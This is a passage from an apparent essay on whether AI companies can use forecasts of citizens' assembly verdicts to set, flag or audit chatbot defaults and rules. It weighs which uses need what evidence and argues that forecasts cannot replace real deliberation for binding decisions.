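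Lafont would probably ask what happened to the objections of the 36 percent. A real assembly records them, so campaigners can quote them in 2030. If the company had relied on the forecast, it would have had only a number, without the objections. She might add that a resident's right not to be deceived should never have been put to a majority vote. Farrell and Han would look for an organisation of families and care workers that could have kept pressing the company after the vote. On Lazar and Manuali's view, an accurate forecast would not make up for the residents' lack of a procedure through which to object.

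Leike anticipated the basic problem when he wrote that a democratic process can have an unreasonable result. His example, the British public's vote to name a research ship "Boaty McBoatface", is much less troubling than this one.

These positions differ on why the verdict was wrong, but they have similar practical implications. The company should have recorded the best arguments against the practice, given people a way to challenge it, and set a date to ask again. Asking again matters especially for a predictor, because one trained on verdicts from 2027 may keep forecasting approval after the public has changed its mind.

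### Four uses and the evidence for each

The evidence a company needs depends on what happens when the forecast, or the verdict it predicts, is wrong:

| Use | Cost of an error | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions for real assemblies | An assembly meets on a less useful question | Better scores than a no-change forecast on outside polls |
| Flagging conflicts with current rules | Staff review a sound rule or overlook a bad one | Sealed audits of randomly chosen rules, with a known rate of false alarms |
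| Setting defaults open to appeal | Users get a default that informed citizens would reject | Recent audits on the same kind of question, and appeals that people decide |
| Making binding decisions | People must obey a decision that nobody made | A real verdict and the legal authority to act on it |

A company can use forecasts to choose which of its defaults to put to an assembly, ranking them by the number of people affected times the chance of rejection. A default that affects 50 million people and has a 30 percent chance of rejection (a product of 15 million) would rank above one that affects a million people and has a 60 percent chance (600,000). The ranking should also account for how badly a wrong default would hurt each person, which the predictor can't determine. Some questions should still be chosen by lottery, because the ranking could miss defaults that the predictor wrongly expects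 an assembly to approve.

This use fits what Lafont calls the anticipatory role of mini-publics, which is to draw attention to decisions the public doesn't yet know about. It doesn't reduce participation, because every successful forecast leads to a meeting.

When a forecast is used to flag a conflict with a company's rule, comparing it with an ordinary survey makes the flag more informative. If the survey finds opposition to the rule and the forecast predicts it too, the company's users disagree with it, and it can't blame their ignorance. If only the forecast predicts opposition, people may support the rule because they haven't heard the arguments, and the company should publish them. Lafont describes similar uses for real mini-publics, which can help citizens challenge an unresponsive government or a settled majority.

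Even a good predictor will raise many false alarms. If an assembly would reject 50 of a company's 1,000 rules, and the predictor catches 80 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the sound ones, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its flags are correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which rules staff should review, but far too unreliable for changing rules automatically.

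A forecast can reasonably set a default if users can easily change it, mistakes are reversible and nobody's rights are at stake. It could set how a chatbot handles swearing, for example, but not whether it may deceive care-home residents. The company should act only on confident forecasts, such as those giving at least a 90 percent chance that an assembly would approve the default. If these forecasts are well calibrated and average 95 percent, an assembly would still reject about 50 of every 1,000 defaults.

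Someone has to find those 50. Appeals should go to people rather than back to the predictor, which would probably repeat its mistake. Users who appeal aren't typical, so a real mini-public should also review some defaults that nobody has challenged. Each default should come with a written reason, the name of the person who approved it and an expiry date. If the mini-public overturns many more than one in twenty of the unchallenged defaults, the company should stop setting defaults this way until it knows why.

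No audit score can justify using a forecast to make binding decisions, because better prediction doesn't supply the missing consent and accountability. Revel and Pénigaud would use pictures of the collective will as "compasses" but reject using them for binding decisions. Lazar and Manuali want language models kept out of formal decisions, and Leike says that important decisions should always involve people. Lafont doubts that even a real mini-public should usually have the power to make binding decisions, although she leaves room for one that shares this power with an institution such as a court.

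Some decisions also need a body that rivals can trust. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that AI companies and governments could slow down together if each had credible assurance that the others were doing so. Evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds can't give that assurance. The paper therefore calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. A competitor in Beijing would trust a forecast from one company's predictor even less than it would trust those evaluators.

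The hardest case is a real assembly that votes to let forecasts settle a narrow class of minor disputes for one year, and can end the arrangement at any time. The vote would supply some of the missing consent, and a named body would be responsible. Lafont replies to arguments of this kind that people who freely choose to defer are still deferring, and that a dictatorship doesn't become a democracy because citizens can revoke it later. The comparison to dictatorship seems too strong for a year of disputes about swearing, but it would be fair if the class of disputes kept growing at each renewal. The assembly could guard against this by requiring a new vote and new audits for each addition.
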